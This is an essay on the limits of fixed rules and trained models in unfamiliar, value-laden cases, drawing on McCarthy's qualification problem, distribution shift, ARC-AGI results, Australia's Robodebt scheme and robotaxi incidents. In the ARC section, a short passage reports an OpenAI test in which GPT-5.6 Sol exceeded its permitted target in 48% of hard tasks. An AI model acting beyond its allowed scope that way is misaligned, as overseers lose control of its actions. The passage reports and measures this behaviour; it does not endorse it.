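# The limits of fixed rules and narrow training in unfamiliar and ethically loaded situations

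## Fixed rules, learned behaviour and situations outside the training data

Automated systems apply rules that people wrote, or models that people trained on examples, to cases that nobody has looked at yet. This works well when the new cases resemble the ones the makers had in mind, but less reliably when circumstances change. Failures can do the most harm in *value-laden situations*, where the right action depends on both the facts and whose interests, rights or duties are at stake.

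Aristotle observed that legislators have to write laws in general terms, that some cases will not fit those terms, and that a judge should then correct the law as the legislator would have done if present. Machine-learning researchers study a related question, *generalisation*, which is how a system behaves on cases that were not in its training data. The worry is that in an unfamiliar situation a system may be incompetent, or may be competent and still do the wrong thing.

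### Three ways of setting behaviour in advance

An imaginary water company must decide when to cut off households that do not pay. It could use a *fixed rule*, an instruction that people write in advance and a system applies the same way to every case. The rule might be to disconnect a household when its bill is 90 days overdue. In principle, anyone can read this rule and see what it leaves out.

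The company could instead fit a model to labelled examples. It collects 50,000 old accounts, each with its record (days overdue, payment history, postcode) and the decision staff made. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the staff decisions as closely as possible. Nobody writes down a condition for disconnection, but people still decide in advance which fields the record contains, whose decisions count as correct, and which years and districts the accounts come from. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the examples came from, together with how often each occurs.

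The third method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn reward. The company might build an *agent*, a system that uses tools to act over many steps, and let it send reminders, offer payment plans and shut valves. If the reward is money collected within six months, that money is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about, which here is a solvent company that keeps its customers supplied. An agent's actions also affect what data it learns from. If it disconnects everybody on day 91, it gets no evidence about who would have paid on day 100. An agent can also remain skilled in a new situation but pursue a goal its trainers did not intend, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*.

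Developers of large language models combine these methods. They first train a model on a large amount of text and then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Many of these examples are *demonstrations*, which show the desired behaviour for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning usually follows. Some developers also write a *constitution* or *model spec*, which describes how the model should behave and why. This text shapes behaviour largely through training, so it does not work like the 90-day rule.

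### What a written rule leaves out

The computer scientist John McCarthy gave the classic account of why written rules cannot cover every case. In a 1980 paper he described the *qualification problem*, which is that nobody can list all the preconditions for a real action to have its intended effect. His example was crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. An author can keep adding requirements until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and readers will still think of others.

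A short rule is usable but fails in cases it doesn't list. Listing more cases means that someone has to check every item before acting, and the list is still never complete. Exceptions also interact, and twenty yes-or-no conditions produce more than a million combinations. An author who has thought hard about each condition separately has considered very few of the combinations.

McCarthy illustrated this with the puzzle *Missionaries and Cannibals*. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagined a solver who proposes walking upstream to a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. If told that bridges are not allowed, the solver suggests a helicopter. If given the standard answer, he objects that the boat may leak. People normally dismiss such possibilities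 without noticing, because they understand what sort of problem the puzzle is. A formal statement of the puzzle contains none of that understanding unless someone adds it.

McCarthy proposed to fix this with a form of reasoning he named *circumscription*. The program assumes that nothing relevant exists beyond what its facts imply. It concludes that the boat will work because it has no information about anything wrong with the boat. This reasoning is *nonmonotonic*, meaning that a new premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. If the program is told that an oar is broken, it no longer concludes that the boat will work. McCarthy therefore called the results conjectures, and he noted that a program might act on its plan at once or might first look for facts that would change it.

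The 90-day rule rests on the same conjecture, since it takes only the number of days into account, and it has no procedure for withdrawing that conjecture. Suppose a patient in one of the indebted households runs a dialysis machine that needs mains water. A clerk who learned this would probably put the file aside. The company can add an exception for registered medical need, but the exception works only if patients know that the register exists, doctors fill in the form and somebody copies the form into the right database.

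### What training error measures

Training seems to offer a way out. If people cannot state the conditions, perhaps a model can pick them up from enough decided cases. To see how far this goes it helps to write down the quantity that training tries to reduce. Let $x$ be the recorded input, $y$ the right answer, $f$ the model and $\ell$ a loss, a number that is 0 for a correct output and 1 for a wrong one. The expected error under a distribution $P$ is

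$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y).$$

The quantity $R_P(f)$ is the share of cases the model gets wrong, with each case weighted by how often it occurs. Developers do not know $P$, so they minimise the average loss over the examples they have. They then check the model on held-back examples from the same source. If that test set is large and they have not tuned the model to it, the model's error rate on it is a fair estimate of $R_P(f)$.

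However, it is an estimate for $P$, so each case counts in proportion to its probability under $P$. If dialysis households make up one case in 10,000 and the model fails on all of them, they add 0.0001 to the expected error. A training algorithm can therefore reduce the error very little by fixing these failures. Cases to which $P$ gives little or no weight are *out of distribution*, and the model's behaviour on those with zero weight does not affect the expected error.

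Two models can therefore perform equally well in training but make different decisions in use. For example, the water company might once have run a trial in a single district where every household in arrears happened to have a doctor's letter on file, while no household elsewhere had one. Staff spared the households with letters from disconnection. One model learns to look for the letter, and another learns the postcode. They give identical answers on all 50,000 accounts, so $R_P$ is the same for both, and another million accounts from the same years would not reveal a difference. When the company later accepts letters from the whole city, the letter model spares the new patients and the postcode model cuts them off. Whether training produces the letter model or the postcode model depends on the model's design, the training algorithm and some luck.

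Trained models still often do well on new cases, because the new cases share structure with the old ones and the models have learned that structure. The formula just doesn't guarantee it. Only experiments can show whether a given model has found the letter or the postcode.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Probability theory lets one split the joint distribution in two ways,

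$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y),$$

and the usual kinds of shift correspond to changes in different factors.

A shift in the inputs changes $P(x)$, while the right answer for each input stays the same. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on group A and 60% accurate on group B, perhaps because the developers had few examples from B. At launch, B makes up 10% of cases, and overall accuracy is

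$$0.9\times 95\%+0.1\times 60\%=91.5\%.$$

Later B grows to 60% of cases:

$$0.4\times 95\%+0.6\times 60\%=74\%.$$

The model has not changed, and its accuracy on each group is the same as before. The 91.5% figure was correct for the original mix of groups, but that mix has changed. The figure was never informative for people in group B, who faced a 40% error rate from the first day.

There is a limit to how bad this can get, provided the old distribution covers the new one. If $Q$ is the distribution in use,

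$$R_Q(f)\le \Big(\max_{x,y}\frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}\Big)R_P(f).$$

In the example, group B became six times as common, so an original error of 8.5% could rise to at most 51%. It actually rose to 26%. The ratio $Q/P$ is finite for a case that is rare in the training data, but if the case is absent from the training data and still occurs in use ($P=0$ and $Q>0$), the ratio is infinite and the original error no longer limits the new one.

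A shift in the frequency of outcomes changes $P(y)$. Suppose the water company's model flags households that will never pay, catching 90% of them and wrongly flagging 5% of those that would have paid. In a recession, half of the households with late accounts will never pay, and about 5% of flagged households are flagged in error. In a recovery, only a tenth will never pay, and the share flagged in error rises to a third. The flag is now much weaker evidence, even though the model's two error rates are unchanged, and staff who learned to trust it during the recession have no obvious reason to stop.

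The last kind changes $P(y\mid x)$, the right answer for a given input. If Parliament bans disconnection for homes with small children, for example, the right answer for some records changes from cutting off the supply to leaving it on. Monitoring the inputs will not reveal this, because they look the same, and testing on old labelled data will not reveal it either, because the labels hold the old answers. Somebody has to notice the change and relabel the data.

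In practice, several kinds of change tend to happen together. A recession changes who falls behind on payments, how many never pay, and quite possibly what the public thinks a decent company should do about unpaid debts.

### Why value-laden situations are harder

Each case so far had one right answer, even if the model missed it. In value-laden situations, the same recorded input can call for different actions, and this can happen in two ways.

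Sometimes the record omits the fact that should decide the case. Suppose two households have identical files, each 95 days overdue with two earlier late payments, but one includes a dialysis patient. A model that uses only the file must treat them the same way. If 2% of households with this file include such a patient, a model that always disconnects is right 98% of the time, and it is the best possible model by the company's own measure. All of its errors affect households with a dialysis patient. More data of the same kind would make the 98% estimate more precise without helping the model identify those households.

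One might reply that the company should weigh errors by their cost. It should, and the arithmetic shows what that requires. Let $C$ be the cost of wrongly cutting off a patient, $c$ the cost of wrongly sparing an ordinary debtor, and $p$ the share of patients among households with this file. Disconnecting has the lower expected cost only if

$$p\,C<(1-p)\,c,$$

which for $p=0.02$ means that $C$ must be less than 49 times $c$. Billing records do not contain this ratio. Someone has to decide how many unpaid bills a company may risk a patient's life for, and many people would refuse to name any number. A developer who counts all errors equally has set $C=c$, perhaps without ever thinking of it as a moral choice.

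Unrecorded facts also hide distribution shift. If hospitals start sending more patients home for dialysis, $p$ may rise from 2% to 10% while every file looks the same as before. The right policy for that file may well have changed, but the company's dashboards would not show the shift.

In other cases, people disagree even when they all have the facts. For example, the owner of a household with two young children and plenty of money might refuse to pay in protest at the company's pollution of a river. Suppose six of ten reviewers would disconnect the household and four would not. The usual practice of using the majority view as the label records "disconnect", and a model with zero error reproduces that label. A panel from another town might split four to six, which would reverse it. Adding reviewers would measure the division of opinion more accurately but would not settle who is right. Keeping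 the 60/40 split as data is more honest, but the company must still either disconnect the household or leave it connected.

This also makes value-laden failures difficult to detect. When a rowboat sinks, its owner can clearly see that the list of preconditions was incomplete. But a household can lose its water under a policy its neighbours dispute without any such sign of failure, and the company's figures may look excellent.

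### Unfamiliar tasks and the ARC-AGI puzzles

For years the more basic worry was about competence, because trained systems seemed to fail at any task they had not practised. The best-known test of this began with *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by François Chollet, then an engineer at Google. He separated skill from the ability to acquire it. A developer can give a system skill at almost any single task by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice, so a high score means little unless one knows how much of each the developer provided. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system gains new skill from limited knowledge and experience.

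His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on small coloured grids. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes grids of at most 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, usually with two to six worked examples of an unknown transformation that the solver must apply to a new grid. The transformation might make objects fall as if under gravity, or remove everything except the largest shape. It changes with every task, which is supposed to make memorising useless.

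A hand-coded program won the first public competition, in 2020. Its author wrote a library of grid operations, and the program tried combinations of them until one reproduced the worked examples. It solved about a fifth of the hidden tasks. On Chollet's distinction, this is skill that a person had built in beforehand, and it was limited to tasks that the library's operations could solve. Learned systems did not do much better for some time. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, reports performance below 20% until 2024.

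Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on its harder successor ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Cognizant reports that a model with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data in about four hours, solved roughly 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. The same approach reached about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, a drop of nearly sixty points, compared with seven for Opus 5. The small model's narrow training carried over to new puzzles of the kind it was designed for, but much less well to the harder kind in ARC-AGI-2.

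The newest version removes the worked examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the tests, presents a set of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and then win. Humans could solve every game, but frontier AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best launch result of 0.37%, and the foundation's April revision put the top figure at 0.50%.

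Those figures look worse than they would on an ordinary scale. The score for each level is the square of the ratio of human actions to AI actions, capped at 1, so a system that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1%, not 10%. Even so, the systems clearly performed poorly. The Decoder also describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran inside a hand-crafted *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and manages what the model can remember. Claude scored 97.1% on a game the harness builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the harness had the same weakness as the 2020 solver.

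Scores on ARC-AGI-3 took about six months to climb. In July, Opus 5 reached 30.2%, against a previous record of 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Decoder reported that the ARC Prize team credited stronger reasoning. OpenAI then argued that the standard harness had limited Sol's performance. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which Sol could keep its reasoning between moves and condense old material when the conversation grew long. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Sol's score as 38.3% with this set-up and 7.8% with the official one. That increase is well over the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two comparisons may use different games or baselines. Chollet accepted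 general-purpose settings like these as fair but ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the highest scores so far. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own memory features. Both runs used semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps out of its public set. Across reasoning settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness but never fell below 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness. Much of Astra's trouble on the Standard harness therefore seems to have been retaining what it had worked out.

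ARC Prize also found that Astra, with the provider's harness, used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Astra turned the games into compact symbolic notes on objects, rules and planned moves. This comes close to what Chollet had asked for, if one counts experience but not money. The Standard run cost about $26,000, while human testers cost roughly $13 per game attempted.

There are some reasons to discount these numbers, though not, on balance, to dismiss them.

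- The yardstick may have moved. The Decoder described the launch baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players, whereas ARC Prize now describes it as the median player who finished the level. If the median player needs twice as many actions, scores rise at most fourfold. That could turn 0.5% into 2%, but nowhere near 62.7%.
- Developers knew the format by the time they built the later models. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3, as The Decoder reports. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, yet scored below the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on data from the genre, though his test cannot show what Anthropic used.
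- Results on the public games are much weaker evidence. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a harness into which the foundation itself had built as much human knowledge as it could reached 95.3% in April. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) separates such self-reported public runs from competition entries, which must play hidden games offline, on one graphics processor, within nine hours.

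Despite the Witness result, it is hard to maintain that current systems fail at a task simply because it is new. That claim was reasonable in March 2026 but had become very doubtful by September. ARC Prize itself says that Astra's performance does not make it a general intelligence, and points out that its games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals. The closed-ended goals matter most here. Each game has a winning state that is the same for every player, and the game confirms when a player has reached it. The cases of the dialysis household and the protester with two children have no such state and no such confirmation.

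A system's competence also doesn't determine how it will behave. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that finished all six levels of the unfamiliar game, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. Astra did so in 0% of cases. The improvement may be real, but OpenAI measured it on a test it designed itself after an earlier incident, so the result estimates error under one distribution of situations. It does not establish whether a model whose abilities carry over to a situation nobody prepared for will also behave well there.

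## Robodebt: an income rule applied to people it did not fit

Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. It contained no trained model and relied mainly on a calculation simple enough to do on paper. Government lawyers had pointed out a flaw in that calculation before the scheme began.

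Much of what the public knows about Robodebt comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview of how the scheme worked and why it lasted so long.

### How the rule produced a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients declared their earnings to the Department of Human Services every fortnight, but employers gave the tax office only a total for the year, or for the part of the year they said the person had worked. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, describes how the department combined the two records. The process worked roughly as follows.

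1. The system took a person's yearly income from the tax office.
2. It divided that income equally among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with what the person had declared for each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to explain. Unless the person could show that the declaration had been right, the department demanded back the benefit that the average implied they should not have had.

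Suppose, with simplified figures, that a fruit picker earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights. She then has no work for the other 13 and draws the full benefit. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above 150. She earned nothing while on benefit, so she was entitled to all of it. The averaging calculation gives

$$\frac{13\times 2000}{26}=1000,\qquad 0.5\times(1000-150)=425,\qquad 13\times 425=5525.$$

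The department therefore demands 5,525 dollars, and a 10% penalty can bring this to 6,077.50. Her true debt is zero.

The calculation assumes that people earn the same amount every fortnight, and it gives the right answer for those who do. An office cleaner might earn 1,000 dollars in every fortnight of the year, claim the full benefit in the same 13 fortnights as the fruit picker, and declare no earnings. She would have been overpaid 5,525 dollars. But the tax office would hold the same total for both women, and the department would hold the same 13 declarations of no income. No calculation on those two records can show which woman was overpaid, so somebody has to find a payslip or ask the employer.

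The real system had some further rules for varied circumstances, and it often averaged income over the dates an employer had given instead of the whole year. If the fruit picker's employer entered the exact dates of the harvest, her false debt would disappear. But employers could enter the whole financial year, so the debt could depend on how carefully payroll staff had filled in a form. Even with exact dates, a casual waiter who stayed on one restaurant's books all year but had shifts in only half the fortnights would still get a demand for 5,525 dollars.

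Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, argued on Austaxpolicy that the department's assumption of steady earnings was unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. His point extends to income support recipients more generally, because people usually claim when their earnings have stopped or fallen.

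Parliament had tied benefits to fortnightly income so that they would help people in the periods when they had little or no money. Averaged income was a poor proxy for that need, just as past medical costs can be a poor proxy for a patient's need for care.

### What automation changed

Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, as Scott Morrison has stressed. He took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said that the anti-corruption investigation supported his evidence about a longstanding practice. The earlier use of averaging is not in dispute, but it involved a good deal of human checking, which the scheme removed.

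Before Robodebt, according to the Royal Commission, a mismatch between tax and benefit records was only a reason to look at a file. Each year the department selected about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide more specific payment information. Officers averaged income only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their actual earnings.

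Under Robodebt, the yearly figure was enough to raise a debt, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. Recipients had to find the evidence themselves, going back up to five years, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

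The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department planned to work through 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and it left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, opening as many cases each week as its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

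An officer who read the fruit picker's file might have noticed that she worked in an orchard and asked when the harvest ended, even without an instruction that mentioned orchards. The online system averaged her income if the letter went to an old address and she never replied. It also did so, without warning her, if she logged on and confirmed her employer's name and the yearly total, both of which were correct. She could avoid the debt only by supplying details that contradicted the average.

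Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people in the online scheme (76%) had debts based on averaging. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so even a person who suspected a mistake could not easily find it.

### Warnings that did not stop it

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, responsible for benefit policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with a law based on actual fortnightly income. Policy staff there added that a debt calculated this way could be wrong. A minute to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal Cabinet considered the following month did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would not change.

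More warnings came after the letters went out. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the responsible minister about false debts and people who could not recover old records. In February 2017 an official named Taylor emailed Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, because she feared Campbell was being misled. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes Taylor as describing "a very dramatic change" in how the department assessed income.

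Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, cancelled some debts calculated by averaging income, ruling that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department complied in each case but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the advice finalised.

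The most consequential check was an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about government. The department paused the online scheme in January 2017 to make improvements, and resumed it after the Ombudsman reported in April that he was satisfied it raised accurate debts on the available information. That conclusion holds for the fruit picker only in the narrow sense that 5,525 dollars follows from a yearly total of 26,000. Checking that software applies its rules correctly does not show that the rules suit the people concerned. Officials also misled the Ombudsman about the 2014 legal advice.

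### Unlawfulness, harm and repayment

Two legal challenges in 2019 changed the government's position. In September the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, said that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income over exactly the dates the employer had given. In November the government stopped raising debts on averages alone, and the Federal Court declared that averages alone were not enough for a decision-maker to conclude that a debt existed.

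In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. It had collected around $751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission's totals are slightly lower. In 2020 the government promised to refund what people had paid and cancel the remaining debts.

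Refunds could not undo much of the harm. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that in 2017 the welfare agency took $11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne. Other people first heard of a debt from a debt collector. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that the inquiry took evidence from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Beach wrote of many documented deaths connected to the debts.

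In June 2021 the court approved a first class-action settlement of about 112 million dollars. The Royal Commission later uncovered documents that the claimants' lawyers had not had, and two members of the class sought to appeal so they could argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million in compensation. Attorney-General Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this would be the largest class-action settlement in Australian history. Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. With legal and administrative costs, the new payments can reach 548.5 million.

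The settlement also covers people who developed a recognised psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. It pays nothing to people who received a notice but whose eventual debt was based on income details they supplied themselves.

### Was the rule at fault, or the officials?

One could object that Robodebt is an example of bad government and has little to do with automated rules. The software worked as officials intended, and they had advice that what they intended was probably unlawful.

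In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they prepared the 2015 proposal, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence. The Royal Commission also describes a manual version of the scheme in 2015. Staff handled the cases, but when people did not respond they still relied on yearly income, which gives the same wrong answer whether a person or a computer applies the rule.

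Dishonesty explains why the scheme got through Cabinet and survived the Ombudsman's scrutiny, but income averaging produced the fruit picker's debt of 5,525 dollars. If Parliament had openly passed a law permitting averaging, honest officials would have sent her the same demand. The debt would have been lawful, and she would still have been paying back help she received when she had no income. Automation also let the department apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of people without hiring enough staff to read their files, so fewer people could notice what was wrong.

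The online system also had ordinary programming faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when an employer's name did not match across records. The department launched it before testing the screens with recipients. These faults made things worse, but fixing them all would have left the income averaging in place.

### What a better rule could have prevented

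A better rule would have prevented most of the false debts. From the start, the system could have applied the Solicitor-General's condition and raised no debt from averaged income without evidence of steady earnings over the relevant dates. When somebody did not reply, the case would have stayed unresolved or gone to an officer who could ask the employer. This would have protected the fruit picker even if nobody read her file. Other rules could have barred automatic penalties and stopped collection while a person disputed a debt.

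Under such a rule, the government may never recover the cleaner's 5,525 dollars if her employer has gone out of business and left no records. The Royal Commission gave some reason to think the overall loss would have been modest, since the old reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money in the years they covered. It also doubted that every debt the scheme recovered was worth the expense of collecting.

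Even when a debt is calculated correctly, collecting it can require judgment. Suppose the cleaner is now seriously ill and a demand for the full sum would leave her unable to pay rent. Someone has to decide whether to pursue the money, how quickly, and whether she is well enough to deal with the department at all. A rule can exempt listed illnesses, but because of the qualification problem, it cannot list every hardship that might matter.

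The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that staff consider each person's circumstances before starting debt recovery, and respond to hardship. It also recommended that staff contact recipients before removing a marker of vulnerability from their file, and that these markers never expire automatically. An expiry date is another fixed assumption, that a person's difficulties will end by a set date.

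Staff need the authority to act on what they learn. When the online system failed, the department brought in large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries, but the averaging continued. Tribunal members had the authority to cancel individual debts and used it. This helped the people who appealed, but the rule stayed the same for everyone else. Protecting both the fruit picker and the cleaner would have required changing the rule and giving officers the power to depart from it.

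Services Australia, which replaced the Department of Human Services, says the government has accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle. The anti-corruption commission says the changes to Cabinet proposals and to dealings with the Ombudsman are in place. The inquiry also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. These reforms appear less settled. In *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation of automated government decisions.

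The 2026 settlement combines a fixed rule with individual judgement. People who paid money towards a debt based entirely on averaging can take 1,750 dollars without proving any further loss. Those with larger losses can instead submit evidence to an assessor, who may interview them. Beach approved the two routes partly because the claimants' circumstances were likely to vary widely. The administrators expect to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028. Running the process may cost up to 60 million dollars, or roughly 500 dollars for each of the about 116,000 people who have registered.

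## Robotaxis, stopped school buses and closed roads

Robodebt relied on a single calculation that officials left in place for years. The software in a *robotaxi*, a driverless taxi, has to recognise things on the road, predict how those things will move and choose between instructions that can conflict. Its makers also revise it regularly, so they can correct or introduce a mistake across a whole fleet within days.

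On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any marked crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at 45 mph, but never classified her as a pedestrian. NTSB investigators wrote that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). According to Streetsblog USA (2019), the software could not predict her path because its label for her kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. By the time it calculated that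 a collision was imminent, normal braking could not prevent it. Uber had ruled out automatic emergency braking in that situation and relied on the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, since an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for switching off Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it.

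Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had the opposite problem in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when its driverless car carried out a manoeuvre that engineers had deliberately included. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of the Cruise car, which hit them too. The car stopped and then tried to pull over, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. It dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (Autoblog, 2023). Pulling out of traffic is sensible after many minor collisions, but with a person under the car the only acceptable action was to stay still. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. It estimated that, without new software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling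 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was driving about two million miles a week by October 2025. At that pace, an event as rare as Cruise estimated would happen once every 5 to 50 weeks.

### Passing stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm. Texas law requires other drivers to stop and wait until the signals end, because children may be crossing the road where the bus hides them from view.

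On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove down the road past the stop arm on the other side. The agency learned of this from a news report and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. It thought similar incidents had very likely happened already, given how many miles Waymo was driving.

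The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, a letter to Waymo dated 20 November 2025, the district's lawyers counted 19 times that the company's robotaxis had illegally passed stopped school buses since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. One car drove past a bus moments after a student had walked in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

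### Two instructions about the same bus

Waymo explained the defect in the recall filing that NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars stop for a school bus with active signals. They also have features that keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. Each instruction seems reasonable, since any driver should stay stopped for a bus that is letting children off, and a considerate driver gets out of the way of a bus that is trying to pull out.

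A school bus falls under both instructions, which apparently caused no trouble for some time. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting at a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and would move off to clear the path while the stop arm was still out. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September.

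In effect, one instruction overrode another. Waymo says the repaired software no longer ranks the need to get out of the way above the need to stay put for a school bus. But the ranking had done no visible harm until the predictions changed. An engineer who reviewed the two instructions in July could have found nothing wrong with either, and might never have seen them conflict. This is the problem of interacting exceptions again, complicated by the fact that a change to a different part of the software caused the conflict. Waymo does not specify in the filing whether its engineers wrote the ranking by hand or a model learned it, so "rule" may be too precise a word for it.

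As far as anyone has reported, the buses behaved the same way in September as they had in spring. Waymo had changed its own software, so the failure didn't require a distribution shift in the outside world. It didn't stem from a reasonable disagreement about values either, since hardly anyone thinks that keeping a bus from waiting matters more than the safety of the children getting off it. Waymo also put the children's safety first, but it still put cars on the road that didn't act on that priority.

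### The fix and the violations after it

Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in how often its robotaxis passed stopped school buses. On 30 October a company safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and Waymo installed new software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

On 5 November Waymo also told the Austin district by letter that updates were in place. Five of the district's 19 violations came after that letter. The installation took until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software, which makes the five violations weaker evidence against the fix than they look. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked in *School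 Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo had stopped driving at those times or planned to.

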